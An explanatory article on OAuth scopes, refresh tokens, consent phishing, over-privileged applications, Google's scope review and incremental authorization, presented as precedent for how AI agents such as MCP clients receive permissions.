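# OAuth scopes, incremental authorization and consent phishing as precedents for AI agent permissions

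## What does a user hand over by clicking "Allow"?

OAuth is an open standard that lets an application act on a person's account at another service without having the person's password. When someone connects a scheduling tool to a calendar, for example, the browser typically opens a page from the calendar service listing the access the tool wants, and the person clicks "Allow". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, maintains OAuth. AI agents can reach mail, files and calendars the same way, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to outside tools, has adopted OAuth.

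Clicking "Allow" gives an application narrower access than a password would, but that access can last much longer than the browser session in which the user granted it. In consent phishing, attackers trick people into granting such access to malicious applications. Designers have tried to keep each grant small through incremental authorization, in which an application asks for a permission only when a feature first needs it. Understanding either practice requires knowing what OAuth replaced and how it works.

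### The problem of shared passwords

In the 2000s, websites that wanted a user's contacts often just asked for the user's email password. Jeff Atwood's *Please Give Us Your Email Password* describes signing up for the review site Yelp, which asked for an email login and password so that it could look for friends among the new member's contacts. Atwood was willing to believe that Yelp meant well, but an email password is in effect a master password, since most other sites send their "forgot password" links to the mailbox. Every site that stores the password also gives thieves another place to steal it from.

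Some recipients of users' passwords did not mean well. In *Bad and Good News on the “just give me your password” front*, Ben Adida (2008) relayed the case of G-Archiver, a program for backing up Gmail accounts. Someone who tried it noticed that it emailed out the username and password of everyone who added an account.

A user who had given a site their password could take back access only by changing that password, as Chris Messina (2007) pointed out in *Announcing OAuth 1.0 Public Draft 1*, and this cut off every other site that had stored the old one. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, added that applications typically kept the password in clear text and that users could not limit how long an application had access or which parts of the account it could reach.

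Some large companies had already solved this problem. Flickr issued a separate token to each application, let the user choose how much access each one got, and let the user withdraw one without disturbing the rest. Google, Yahoo and AOL each had a different system, and small developers who lacked the resources to write code for every one asked users for their passwords instead. OAuth generalized Flickr's pattern so that any service could implement it. Messina borrowed the comparison to a valet key, which lets an attendant park the car but not open the trunk. The comparison explains limited access well, but it doesn't fit how long access lasts, because a driver gets the valet key back at the end of the evening, whereas an application may keep its key for months.

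OAuth 2.0 replaced the first version in 2012 and became the standard way to protect programs' access to online services, according to *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues), guidance that the IETF published in January 2025. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), still a draft, combines the accumulated corrections into a single text.

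### One calendar, step by step

When a scheduling application requests access to a user's calendar to find free hours, the exchange involves four OAuth roles. The user is the resource owner, who can grant access. The scheduler is the client. The service that stores the calendar is the resource server. The authorization server identifies the user, shows the consent screen and issues tokens. The calendar company may run both servers, even on the same machine, and one authorization server may issue tokens for several resource servers.

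Before anyone uses the scheduler, its developer normally registers it with the authorization server. The developer supplies a redirect URI, the address to which the authorization server will later send the user's browser, and receives a public client identifier. Hardt and colleagues let each authorization server decide whether and how to check who the developer is.

The authorization-code flow, the usual way of getting a token on a user's behalf, begins when the user clicks something like "Connect my calendar". The scheduler sends the browser to the authorization server with a request. Simplified, it has these fields:

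| Field | Example value | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| response_type | code | Asks for an authorization code, which the scheduler will trade for a token |
| client_id | scheduler-417 | Identifies the registered application |
| redirect_uri | the scheduler's return page | Tells the authorization server where to send the browser afterwards |
| scope | calendar.read | Names the permission that the scheduler wants |
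| state | k7Qz | Comes back unchanged, so that the scheduler can match the answer to the request |
| code_challenge | 6fdkQaPm… | Carries the hash of a secret that the scheduler keeps to itself |
| code_challenge_method | S256 | Names the method of hashing |

A scope is a named permission. OAuth leaves each service to define its own scopes, so the service decides how finely a user can divide up access. A client requests several scopes by listing them with spaces in between, and each one adds to what the client may do.

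The last two fields belong to PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). For every request the scheduler generates a fresh random string of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and keeps it. It sends only a value computed from that string:

code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier))

SHA-256 is a one-way function, so anyone with the verifier can compute the challenge, but nobody can feasibly recover the verifier from the challenge.

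The authorization server then verifies the user's identity through a password, passkey, second factor or existing browser session. OAuth does not prescribe the method, and none of the login passes through the scheduler. A user who is already logged in may go straight to the consent screen.

The consent screen names the application and describes the permission in the calendar company's words. If the user clicks "Allow", the authorization server can store a record, called the grant, that this user has allowed this client these scopes. The server may give less access than the client asked for, but it must then tell the client. Hardt and colleagues let the server prompt the user every time or only the first time, depending on how reliably it can verify the client's identity.

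The authorization server now sends the browser back to the redirect URI with an authorization code attached. An attacker who could alter that address would receive the code, so Lodderstedt and colleagues require the server to compare the address in the request with the registered one character by character, except for port numbers when an application runs on the user's own machine. The code works only once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most. The server sends a code instead of a token because web addresses end up in browser histories and server logs, and a token in the address would end up there too.

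To get a token, the scheduler contacts the authorization server directly, without going through the browser. It sends the code, the code verifier and its own credentials, if it has any. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from the original request. A thief who has copied the code from the browser cannot get a token without the verifier. This protection, called PKCE, was first designed for phone apps. Lodderstedt and colleagues require it for clients that have no credentials of their own and recommend it for the others. The OAuth 2.1 draft requires it for all clients, with a narrow exception.

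This check establishes only that the program redeeming the code is the program that made the request, so a dishonest application that made its own request also passes.

If all is in order, the authorization server answers with something like this:

```
{
  "access_token": "2YotnFZF…",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "refresh_token": "tGzv3JOk…"
}
```

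The scheduler presents the access token with each request for calendar data. "Bearer" means that whoever holds the token can use it without further proof of identity. The number is the token's lifetime in seconds, here one hour, and the scope field lists what the server actually granted. The refresh token lasts longer, and the scheduler can exchange it for new access tokens without asking the user again. An authorization server doesn't have to issue a refresh token. If it does, the scheduler sends that token only to the authorization server, never to the calendar.

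The user doesn't see the remaining steps. The scheduler asks the resource server for next week's events and attaches the access token. The resource server checks that the token is still valid, was issued for this service and has a scope that covers reading events, then returns them. When the access token expires an hour later, the scheduler sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. The scheduler may ask for the same scope or a narrower one, but not a wider one.

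### Logging in, allowing, and being allowed

Logging in and clicking "Allow" do different things, though users can easily mistake them for one act because both happen within a few seconds on one website. Logging in authenticates the user, confirming that the person at the keyboard is the account holder, while clicking "Allow" authorizes the scheduler to act on that person's account within particular scopes. Hardt and colleagues stress that OAuth is "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol". "Sign in with…" buttons blur the distinction because many of them use OpenID Connect, a login protocol built on top of OAuth, and send the browser on the same round trip.

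The service may refuse a request even when the token is valid and the request falls within its scope. Suppose a company does not let its staff see the director's calendar. A staff member who grants calendar.read to the scheduler does not give it access to the director's calendar, because users cannot pass on access they do not have. Hardt and colleagues therefore have the resource server check its own policy requirements as well as the token's expiry and scope.

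How much of that decision remains in practice depends on how the service is built. According to the same draft, one advantage of OAuth is that the authorization server can evaluate the policies once, when it issues a token, and the resource server then only has to validate the token. This is quicker and simpler, particularly for a company that has to keep many servers consistent. It also means that whether access is appropriate is decided near the moment of consent, and that decision applies to later calls until the token expires.

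Multi-factor login protects only the authentication step. A second factor makes it hard for a stranger to log in as the user, but it cannot test whether the scheduler deserves access, because the person looking at the consent screen really is the user and has passed every check. In consent phishing, an attacker registers an application and persuades the user to approve it on the genuine consent screen. Hardt and colleagues state that even phishing-resistant authenticators, such as passkeys, "do not protect against consent phishing".

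The second factor is not checked again, because the scheduler presents tokens instead of logging in. Anyone who steals and replays those tokens also avoids the check. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe refresh tokens as an attractive target because a thief who can use one can obtain new access tokens and act on the user's behalf without logging in.

OAuth is still better than giving applications the user's password. Users log in only at the authorization server, so the calendar company can introduce passkeys without any application having to change. OAuth 2.0 included a variant in which the client collected the user's password and exchanged it for a token. Lodderstedt and colleagues now forbid it, partly because it does not fit two-factor login and partly because it trains people to type their passwords in the wrong places, a habit OAuth was meant to break.

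### Permission for later

After the click, the scheduler can read the calendar at night or next month, even if the user never opens it again. It needs this access because it would be of little use if the user had to be present for every lookup. Refresh tokens also add some safety, because they allow access tokens to be short-lived and narrow, so a leaked one does less damage. But the refresh token represents everything the user granted that client. The authorization server decides how long it remains usable, and the protocol has no field for telling even the client when it will expire. Hardt and colleagues recommend letting users see which clients have access and revoke it, but this only helps users who remember to check.

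OAuth is a precedent for AI agents because one decision creates a standing authority, and somebody or something else decides later how to use it. The scheduler's developer settled most of those uses in advance, and a user can form a fair idea of them from what the product does. An agent with the same token may decide during the task which entries to read and what to do with them. A draft charter for the IETF's OAuth working group notes that delegation becomes "increasingly involved and complex" as automated agents act for users and organizations. The user still clicks "Allow" only once, before the agent has chosen any of its actions.

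## Why do applications ask for more access than they need?

The permissions on a consent screen depend on which scopes the service chose to offer and which of those the application's developer chose to request. Both choices tend to allow more access than the application needs. In 2008 Adrienne Felt and David Evans examined 150 Facebook applications and found that 90% had unnecessary access to private data, according to *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021). In *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016), Harkous, Rahman and colleagues reviewed 100 applications that worked with Google Drive and judged 64 of them over-privileged. In *OAuthHub* (2026), Li, Tian and Jin found that 50 of 62 applications from the Google Workspace Marketplace, a store for add-ons to Google's office tools, were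 over-privileged.

The two teams measured excess access differently, so the rise from 64% to 81% doesn't show that developers have become more likely to ask for too much. Harkous and colleagues compared each request with the narrowest suitable scope that Google already offered, so all 64 developers could have asked for less. Li and colleagues compared each request with the data the application needed to do its job, even if Google offered no scope that narrow. Both teams had to infer that need from outside, and may have missed features that an application's description left out.

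### Why developers overask

Some developers request broad access because no narrower scope exists. According to Li and colleagues, Uber had to request access to all of a user's mail for a feature that needed the itineraries in flight confirmation emails, because Gmail had no scope for those messages alone. A service can add narrower scopes, as Google Calendar did with one that reveals only whether a person is free or busy. But it can hardly add one for every purpose, since applications use data as varied as receipts and hotel bookings, and developers must learn each new scope.

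Where a narrow scope exists, it may be less convenient for developers. Google Drive has long had a per-file scope, which lets an application open only a file that the user picks in a window supplied by Google. With full access, a developer can build a custom file browser and fetch anything in the background. Harkous and colleagues found that 48 of the applications they reviewed needed only the per-file scope. Sixteen applications requested the per-file scope together with full access, which already included it. The researchers could not tell whether these developers were incompetent or meant to mislead.

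Developers also want to avoid interrupting the user a second time. GMass, a service for sending email campaigns from Gmail, considered requesting access to Google Sheets only when a user clicked the button to connect a spreadsheet. According to its post *Google OAuth's Incremental Authorization is Useless*, it was put off because the second consent screen would list the Gmail permission again beside the new one, which might alarm people who had granted it minutes earlier. Avoiding this would have meant keeping track of several tokens for each user.

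Applications also request access for features that don't exist yet. Google's *Data Portability API user data and developer policy* tells developers not to "future proof" their access this way. Google's help page *Requesting Minimum Scopes* lists rejection for unbuilt features as a common issue, which suggests the practice is fairly widespread.

An all-or-nothing consent screen makes it easier for applications to ask for more access than they need, because a user who objects to one permission has to give up the whole application. Google announced finer control in 2018, but Balash and colleagues found in September 2021 that Dropbox and Zoom still presented their requests as a single package. Screens with a checkbox for each scope let users refuse individual permissions, but only where services and developers use them.

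All of these reasons rest on the fact that, for years, developers lost almost nothing by asking for broad access. Registering an application with Google was free, and a developer could request someone's entire Drive as easily as a single file. The user carried most of the risk. Developers did lose some customers, and GMass reports that invasive permissions are among the most common reasons people give for uninstalling its extension. But those losses come after the request and are hard to trace to any particular scope.

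### Pokémon GO, July 2016

Applications can also request too much access by mistake. When Niantic released the game Pokémon GO in July 2016, iPhone players could sign in with a Google account. The game only needed to identify the player, but Google listed it as having full access to the account. Adam Reeve of Red Owl Analytics warned that Niantic could control players' entire accounts. He soon backed away from that claim and security experts disputed it, as The Fader reported in *Pokémon Go Developer Blames Full Google Data Access On An "Error"* (2016).

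The security company Trail of Bits examined the game's sign-in request in *Why I didn't catch any Pokemon today* (2016). The request included a scope called OAuthLogin, which is used mainly by Google's own programs, such as the Chrome browser. Google's public tool for testing scopes would not issue it. The game's sign-in did not describe the permissions it requested, and it silently restored them if a player revoked them. Trail of Bits added the next day that a token with this scope gave very little access at first, but that its holder could use undocumented methods to exchange it for tokens that reached all the data in the account, including Gmail. The difference between the token's initial access and the access it could be exchanged for may explain why experts disagreed.

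Niantic said that the game had read only each player's user ID and email address, and that Google had verified this. By 13 July an updated version of the game requested only basic profile information, and Google was due to reduce the permissions it had already granted, so players did not have to do anything. Trail of Bits noted that administrators of company accounts could look up the scopes an application held, but it found no equivalent for personal accounts, so an ordinary player had little chance of discovering what the game could do.

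### Permission on behalf of friends

Google could shrink the Pokémon GO grants because, by Niantic's account, only basic data had left. Facebook's friends permission caused a much larger problem. From 2010, people who installed a Facebook application could give it data about friends who had never used it. Facebook sent the friends' data "based solely on App Users' granted permission", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). The complaint lists thirty kinds of data, including birthdays, photos, relationships, work history, and religious and political views.

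Friends could opt out, but the setting was on a page about applications, separate from the main privacy settings. People who used no applications had no reason to look there. Someone who had restricted a post to "Friends" could easily believe that only friends would see it. Facebook also didn't generally vet developers, who only had to tick a box agreeing to its policies.

The best-known use of this permission was a survey application that Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says in its *Complaint* against Kogan and the consultancy's chief executive, Alexander Nix, that the application scored people's personalities from the pages they had "liked" so that the company could match the scores to voter records. It collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 users in the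 United States and from 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 friends for each person who consented.

Even the users' own consent was flawed. Half of the survey participants at first refused access to their profiles. The operators then promised that the application would not download names or other identifiable information. But it did collect the Facebook user ID, which leads directly to a person's profile.

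Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end the friends permission, and gave existing applications another year. Kogan's application predated the change, so it still had access when it gathered its data that summer. The Justice Department alleges that private arrangements let dozens of developers keep their access after the deadline, some until June 2018. In July 2019, the month the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against the company, Facebook admitted in *Cleaning Up Data Access for Partners* (2019) that some partners still had access to friends' data through old code.

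Facebook's partial defence was that it had disclosed the practice. The court in *In re Facebook, Inc.*, a case brought by users, noted that from roughly 2009 to 2015 the company's terms described how developers could obtain information through friends. California law required the court to assume that users had read and agreed to those terms, whether or not they had. But a friend who accepted general terms on joining Facebook had not made a decision about Kogan's survey. Requesting fewer scopes for the survey-taker's own profile would not have solved that problem, because the survey-taker was still deciding whether to share the friends' data. Mailboxes and shared calendars raise a milder form of the problem today, since they are full of information from people who will never see the consent screen.

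### What users understand and remember

People don't always know what they have agreed to, though courts may presume that they do. In spring 2021, Balash and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users about the access they remembered granting. Of these, 214 returned for a second survey and installed a browser extension that read the list of applications connected to their accounts, so the researchers could compare memory with the record. Among those who returned, 95 had said that they had never given an outside application access or weren't sure, and the record showed that 52 of them had.

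The second survey showed the 143 participants who had connected applications up to three of those applications. A third could not recall authorizing at least one of them, and 49% had not known that at least one could access data in their Google account. 61% considered at least one permission unnecessary. Four in five said they rarely or never reviewed their list of connected applications. The sample was younger than the general population, and the researchers suspected that some participants overstated how much they remembered, so the share who had forgotten an authorization may be higher than reported.

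Participants worried most about applications seeing their "personal info" and less about broader access to mail or calendars. Balash and colleagues attributed this partly to participants extending their trust in Google to the applications. One participant reasoned "That it was okay since Google was allowing it". Only a handful of answers expressed that idea, however. A simpler explanation for some of the lack of concern is that people who install a mail application expect it to handle mail. Participants rated permission to read, send and delete Gmail messages as the most necessary of the common permissions.

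Better labels may not help much. Harkous and colleagues showed 210 people access requests that all included permissions the application did not need. Participants accepted 39% of the requests on a copy of Google's standard screen and 42% on a screen that marked the unneeded permissions. That difference is well within chance, even though the participants had signed up to try a privacy tool and were probably warier than most people. Acceptance fell to about 23% when the screen displayed a sample of the person's own files, such as a photo or a passage of text, and to 16% when it displayed what software could infer from the files, such as who the person's closest collaborators were.

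Users might respond differently to a smaller request. Li and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States how likely they would be to approve access for Zoom, Uber and the note-taking application Notability, showing each person either the usual broad request or a narrow one. For Zoom, 42.5% were unlikely to approve the broad request, compared with 12% for the narrow one. The share unlikely to approve was 56% lower with the narrow request for Uber and 78% lower for Notability. More than nine in ten understood that the broad requests gave full access to the data concerned.

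That level of understanding seems to clash with the forgetfulness in the 2021 survey, but the tasks were different. Li and colleagues directed people's attention to the screen and asked them what it meant. In everyday use, people have to get past the screen to do what they want, and one participant in the 2021 survey recalled of such a request, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all."

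Narrow scopes are useful even if many people click through the consent screen without reading it, because the resource server enforces them anyway. They also limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. With a token that only allows reading a calendar, a thief can see the person's appointments, but with one for the whole mailbox, the thief can read password-reset messages for the person's other accounts. Trail of Bits called the tokens in the Pokémon GO case "nearly equivalent to passwords", which OAuth was supposed to avoid.

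The same limit applies if criminals break into the developer's servers, or if the developer sells the company to someone less careful. Google's *Best Practices* for developers recommends tying tokens to a cryptographic key held by the application, which makes a stolen token useless without the key. An intruder who controls the application can use the key too, and then only the scope limits what they can reach.

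### Review by the platform

Since users rarely hold developers to narrow requests, Google began to do so itself. It announced stricter rules in October 2018, months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and a *Wall Street Journal* report on outside companies with access to Gmail messages. The rules took effect in January 2019. Google now sorts scopes into three classes, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an expected time for each kind of review:

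| Class | Example | Review | Expected time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-sensitive | Drive files that the user opens or creates with the application | Name, logo and ownership of the web domain | 2–3 business days |
| Sensitive | Sending mail, without reading it | Whether the request fits the application's use and is no wider than necessary | 10 business days |
| Restricted | Reading all mail, or all files in Drive | The same questions in more depth, and usually an outside security assessment | 6 weeks |

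For a restricted scope, Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires the application to be a permitted type. The developer must explain in writing why a narrower scope would not be enough, and record a video showing the consent screen and how the application uses each sensitive or restricted scope. If the application handles the data on a server, an approved assessor must check its security every year. Applications that skip the review show users a warning, and Google limits them to 100 new users. Software that a company builds only for its own staff is exempt.

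This process works well for catching the ordinary causes of excess. A reviewer can see that a PDF converter doesn't need access to an entire Drive, and Google's help page lists many broad scopes alongside the narrower ones that reviewers recommend instead. Reviewers also reject scopes for features that the developer hasn't built. But they can only recommend scopes that exist. IMAP, an old and widely used protocol for reading mail, works with a single Gmail scope that covers the entire mailbox, so a developer who wants less access has to rebuild the application on Google's own interface. The high share of excess that Li and colleagues found, in a paper published seven years after the rules took effect, is consistent with this limit.

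The classes also treat exposing data as more serious than acting on a person's behalf. Permission to read only the headers of a person's messages is restricted, while permission to send messages in that person's name is sensitive, the lower class. This ranking may be wrong for AI agents, which act as well as read.

Unlike the review of scopes, the security assessment tests an application's protections, such as login, access control and encryption. It has two levels, and Google's *Security Assessment* page says the level depends on the number of users, the scopes and other signs of risk. At the lower level the developer runs the tests and a laboratory checks the evidence, while at the higher level the laboratory tests the running application, as Khalil explains in *Google CASA 2026* (2025), a guide from a security-testing company. The tests can expose a badly protected server, but a company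 may protect its data well and still misuse it. Unroll.me, which helped people unsubscribe from mailing lists, apologized in 2017 after reports that it sold data from users' mail to companies such as Uber. Google's policies now restrict such uses, but a laboratory test of the software would be unlikely to reveal a breach of them.

Small developers objected mostly to the price. When the scheme began, assessments cost between $15,000 and $75,000 or more a year, according to *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes* (The Register, 2019). James Ivings, whose small company made a tool for unsubscribing from bulk email, said the company might have to shut down. He argued that more granular access rules would do more good, and contrasted GitHub's specific permissions with Google's "you-can-now-read-everything" ones.

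Prices have since fallen sharply. Khalil puts the published range in November 2026 at roughly $675 to $5,400, depending on the laboratory and the level. Developers pay the assessor directly, and Google takes no fee. Even the minimum can matter to someone working alone. In the forum thread *CASA Assessment* (2026), a developer posting as Temple in May 2026 expected to pay at least $675 for each of two small utilities and wondered whether they could earn it back.

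The fee does give developers a reason to ask for less, which they mostly lacked before. Another forum member told Temple that developers can often manage with sensitive scopes, which need no outside assessment. An application that only sends mail can do this. Ivings's tool had to read people's mail to find the subscriptions, so a product like his can't use the narrower scopes and needs an assessment every year.

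## Does asking for each permission when it is needed solve the problem?

Asking for each permission when it is needed helps people who use only some of an application's features, because they never grant access for the rest. It helps people who use every feature much less, because they eventually grant as much access as one broad request would have covered, and the application keeps all of it.

William Denniss of Google tried to make this practice, called incremental authorization, part of the OAuth standard. His *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization* (2020) explains that developers otherwise have to request every scope at the start, or request scopes separately and keep track of a grant for each. It proposes that applications ask in stages while the authorization server adds each approval to a single grant. MCP now has its own version of incremental authorization, called step-up authorization.

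### How the server adds a scope

The method depends on whether the client can keep a credential secret. An application that runs on its developer's server, which OAuth calls a confidential client, can store a credential there and use it to prove its identity to the authorization server. A phone or desktop application is a public client, because anyone with a copy can extract any credential stored in it.

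A confidential client adds the parameter include_granted_scopes=true to its authorization request. If the user approves the new scope, the server issues tokens that also cover the scopes the user had already granted that client, so the client doesn't have to store a list of them.

Instead, a public client uses a parameter called existing_grant to also send the refresh token from the earlier approval when it exchanges the new authorization code for tokens. The server checks that this refresh token is still valid and belongs to the same client and user, then issues new tokens covering both the old and new scopes.

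The difference exists because some public clients can be impersonated. A client identifier isn't secret, and some public clients have redirect URIs that another program can claim. If the server merged scopes based on the identifier alone, an impostor could ask for one harmless scope and receive everything the user had granted to the real application. Denniss therefore forbids include_granted_scopes for public clients that can be impersonated. The existing_grant method is safer because the impostor would also need the real application's refresh token.

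Denniss argued that once applications can add scopes later, they have no technical reason to request everything at once. He recommended that servers limit each request to what a single feature would reasonably need. The 2018 version of his draft only recommended this, but by 2020 the draft included an error, overbroad_scope, that a server could use to refuse an excessive request, such as one for calendar and mail together. Each server's operator would decide what counted as too broad.

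The overbroad_scope error would have spared users some decisions, since they would never have seen the excessive request. Google doesn't seem to have adopted it. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* lists seven common errors that a request can produce, and this one is not among them.

### Calendar first, mail later

Suppose that the scheduling application from the first section runs on its developer's server and has gained a second feature, which finds meeting proposals in the user's mail. It asks for each scope when the user first needs it and sets include_granted_scopes each time:

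| Step | Scopes requested | Scopes in the new token if the user agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-in | openid, profile | openid, profile |
| First use of the calendar feature | calendar.read | openid, profile, calendar.read |
| First use of the mail feature | mail.read | openid, profile, calendar.read, mail.read |

If the user declines the third request, the server returns an error and issues no new token. The scheduler still has its grant from the second step, so it can keep reading the calendar with the mail feature switched off. Denniss advises clients to keep the existing grant after a refusal and not to repeat the request immediately, because repeating it could leave the user "feeling badgered".

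If the scheduler had left out include_granted_scopes at the second step, the new token would have covered only the calendar, and the scheduler would have had to manage two tokens. Merging the permissions is more convenient, but it makes each token more powerful. After the third approval, the token the scheduler uses to look for a free hour also gives access to the mailbox. The scheduler can still request a narrower access token at each refresh, but its developer has to write the code to do so.

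The server also has to decide what to display at the third step. Denniss expected servers to hide the scopes that the user had already approved, or to mark them as approved. But he warned that users may assume the list on the screen shows everything the application can do. Ajay Goel, the founder of GMass, disliked seeing old permissions repeated on Google's screen. In April 2020 he suggested listing the new permission first, with the existing ones underneath, labelled as already granted. This would address both concerns, since the user would see a small request and still be reminded of the total.

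### A lapsed draft and a working product

Denniss submitted the first version of the incremental authorization draft to the IETF in July 2017, and the OAuth working group took it up in 2018. The last version, 04, is dated 3 May 2020. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and this one expired that November. The IETF has since archived it, so incremental authorization has never become a standard.

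This made little difference at Google, which had already built the feature when Denniss based the first version of his draft on it. Google's *Using OAuth 2.0 for Web Server Applications* documents include_granted_scopes and recommends asking for access in context. Google also merges permissions more broadly than the draft, which covers only scopes that the user granted to the same client. Google's combined authorization includes scopes granted through any client in the developer's project, so a permission given to a desktop application can be included in a token for the same company's phone application.

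The method for public clients was less successful. Google's desktop guide does not list include_granted_scopes as an authorization request parameter or existing_grant as a token exchange field.

### Letting users refuse part of a request

Incremental authorization leaves the timing to the developer, who may still ask for everything at sign-in. Google has therefore also given users a way to break up a bundled request, which it calls granular permissions. Rana and Azad (2021), two product managers at Google, described how the consent screen changed:

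- From mid-2019, an application that asked for several scopes produced a separate screen for each one.
- In July 2021, Google put these choices on a single screen.
- In October 2021, it simplified requests for a single scope, which users could now approve with one tap.

The last change rewarded developers who asked for one permission at a time. Rana and Azad said it would raise the share of people who consent, though they gave no figures.

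Google's *How to handle granular permissions* uses the example of a productivity application that requests both mail and calendar access from someone who wants to use only its calendar features. The person can tick one box and leave the other empty, so developers can no longer assume that a user who clicks "Allow" has granted every scope requested. Checkboxes appear when an application requests at least two scopes beyond basic sign-in, or combines sign-in with at least one other scope. If it requests only one scope beyond sign-in, and not sign-in itself, there is no checkbox and the user allows or declines the request.

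Older applications kept the all-or-nothing screen for years. CloudSponge, which makes a contact-picking tool for address books, passed on a notice from Google that users of these applications would be able to approve permissions individually from 17 June 2024. Google then gradually extended this control to add-ons and scripts for its office products. It said in its notices of January 2025, May 2025, November 2025 and January 2026 that the new screen applies only to new grants, so permissions that users had already approved as a package stayed in force.

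### Microsoft's two kinds of consent

Microsoft lets developers choose between a fixed list of permissions and incremental consent. With the fixed list, the developer enters every permission in the application's registration, and the user sees them all at once. Microsoft notes that this keeps the code simple but can discourage users from approving. With incremental consent, the application lists scopes in each request, and any the user approves are added to those granted earlier.

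An application that requests a fixed list of permissions can ask for much more than it is about to use. In one of Microsoft's examples, an application requests a token for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to mail, calendars and contacts. The consent screen lists the user's profile and contacts, but also access to Azure Key Vault, a separate service for storing secrets, because the developer had registered for that too. The user approves access to both services, but the token works only for Graph.

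Incremental consent works less well inside organizations. An administrator can approve an application once for all employees, but the approval screen shows only the permissions the developer registered in advance and omits any others the application may request later. Microsoft therefore recommends that developers register every permission that needs an administrator's approval, and generally every permission the application might request in stages. An employee may then never see the staged requests, because the administrator has already approved them all.

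Microsoft's tokens also accumulate permissions. Each access token works for only one service, but it carries every permission the application holds for that service. Graph covers both calendars and mail, so after the third step the scheduler's token would again give access to both, without any special parameter.

### Evidence from Android

Some of the best evidence on asking for permissions in context comes from phones. Before version 6.0, released in 2015, Android asked for an app's permissions at installation, and anyone who objected to one of them could not use the app. Since then, apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions while running, usually when a feature needs them.

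In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 Android users for six weeks and asked for their reasons immediately after each permission decision. Participants accepted 84% of requests. Refusal rates ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone. Under the old system, people who wanted the application would have had to grant the other 16% as well. Participants said they were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted, which implies that they agreed somewhat reluctantly to about 8% of all requests.

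*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) sampled the permission decisions of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions over 30 days. Whether participants expected the application to need a permission was one of the main influences on their decisions. They were more than twice as likely to deny a request they had not expected. They denied requests about half as often when the application gave an explanation.

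These results support asking in context, since people are more likely to expect a microphone request just after tapping a record button. The result on explanations is less reassuring because developers write the explanations themselves, and a dishonest developer can write a convincing one.

Asking at the right time doesn't guarantee that users understand the request, either. Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, collected the permission settings of 4,636 Android users, interviewed 20 people and surveyed 1,559. They found several common misunderstandings about run-time permissions, and criticized phone systems for giving users very little information when requesting a permission. Users may also have partly decided before the request appears. Bugiel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 Android users in the United States and concluded that reviews, the type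 of application and the trust of other people shape permission choices well before the prompt.

The Android figures are only a rough guide to OAuth. Granting a phone permission takes one tap inside the application, whereas an OAuth request sends the user to another website, where they may first have to choose an account. Each additional OAuth request is therefore more disruptive, so developers have more reason to avoid it.

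### What developers object to

Many users leave the boxes empty, which is a problem for an application that needs those permissions. CloudSponge found that only about 33.5% of people ticked the extra boxes on Google's consent screen. The others continued without ticking them, and the company's contact picker then showed them an empty address book.

Those people were using a tool whose only purpose was to find their contacts, so CloudSponge is probably right that most of them misread the screen, though some may have meant to refuse. Refusal is the default on Google's screen, so a person who goes straight to the button refuses, possibly without noticing. Android makes people choose between allowing and denying.

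CloudSponge also objected that Google's scopes don't match what users are trying to do. Google keeps the contacts that people save separate from those it collects automatically from their mail, and each list has its own scope. Someone looking for a friend's address must therefore approve two permissions to do one thing. CloudSponge's workaround is to request all the permissions at once and then, if the user leaves any boxes unchecked, to ask again for the missing ones one at a time. In the worst case, the user sees three consent screens.

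Some applications cannot work with partial consent. Johannes Passing develops IAP Desktop, a tool for connecting to machines on Google's cloud service. In *Dealing with partial consent in Google OAuth clients* (2022), he explains that the tool needs one very broad scope because Google offers no narrower one that covers the connection. The checkbox for that scope is unticked by default on Google's consent screen, and developers cannot mark it as required. If a user misses it, the tool cannot do anything. Google's own command-line program asks for four scopes, but its consent screen has no checkboxes.

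Google tells developers in this position to explain, before the consent screen appears, why the application needs several permissions. If the user still refuses some, the application should disable the features that need them and ask again only after the user has clearly tried to use one of those features. CloudSponge's automatic second request nearly breaks this rule, although its users have just asked to see their contacts.

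Google's checkbox rules also suggest a partial answer to Passing. If an application signs the user in first and then requests its one essential scope separately, the second screen has no checkbox for the user to miss. The user sees an extra screen, but each question is clear. An administrator can also mark an application as trusted, which removes the checkboxes for everyone in the organization.

Some companies tell customers to tick every box. ReportGarden's *Important Update April 2025* (2025) asked customers to grant full permissions when they linked their Google accounts, to avoid disruptions to their data. For customers who follow such advice, the choice is again all or nothing.

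None of these remedies reduces the access of an application whose main feature needs every scope it requests. A program that backs up a whole mailbox needs access to all of it from the first day. Only a narrower scope would help here, if the service offers one.

### A grant that grows more easily than it shrinks

When an app requests more scopes, approving adds them to the user's existing grant and declining leaves the grant unchanged, so neither answer removes access the user gave earlier. Someone who tries the scheduler's mail feature once and never opens it again has still granted access to the mailbox.

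Somebody has to act to reverse this. A server may let users remove old scopes when they approve a new one, and users can revoke an application's access in their account settings. An application can also give up its own access, but at Google, revoking a token for a combined authorization cancels every scope in it. To give up its mailbox access this way, the scheduler would also have to give up its calendar access and then request the calendar again.

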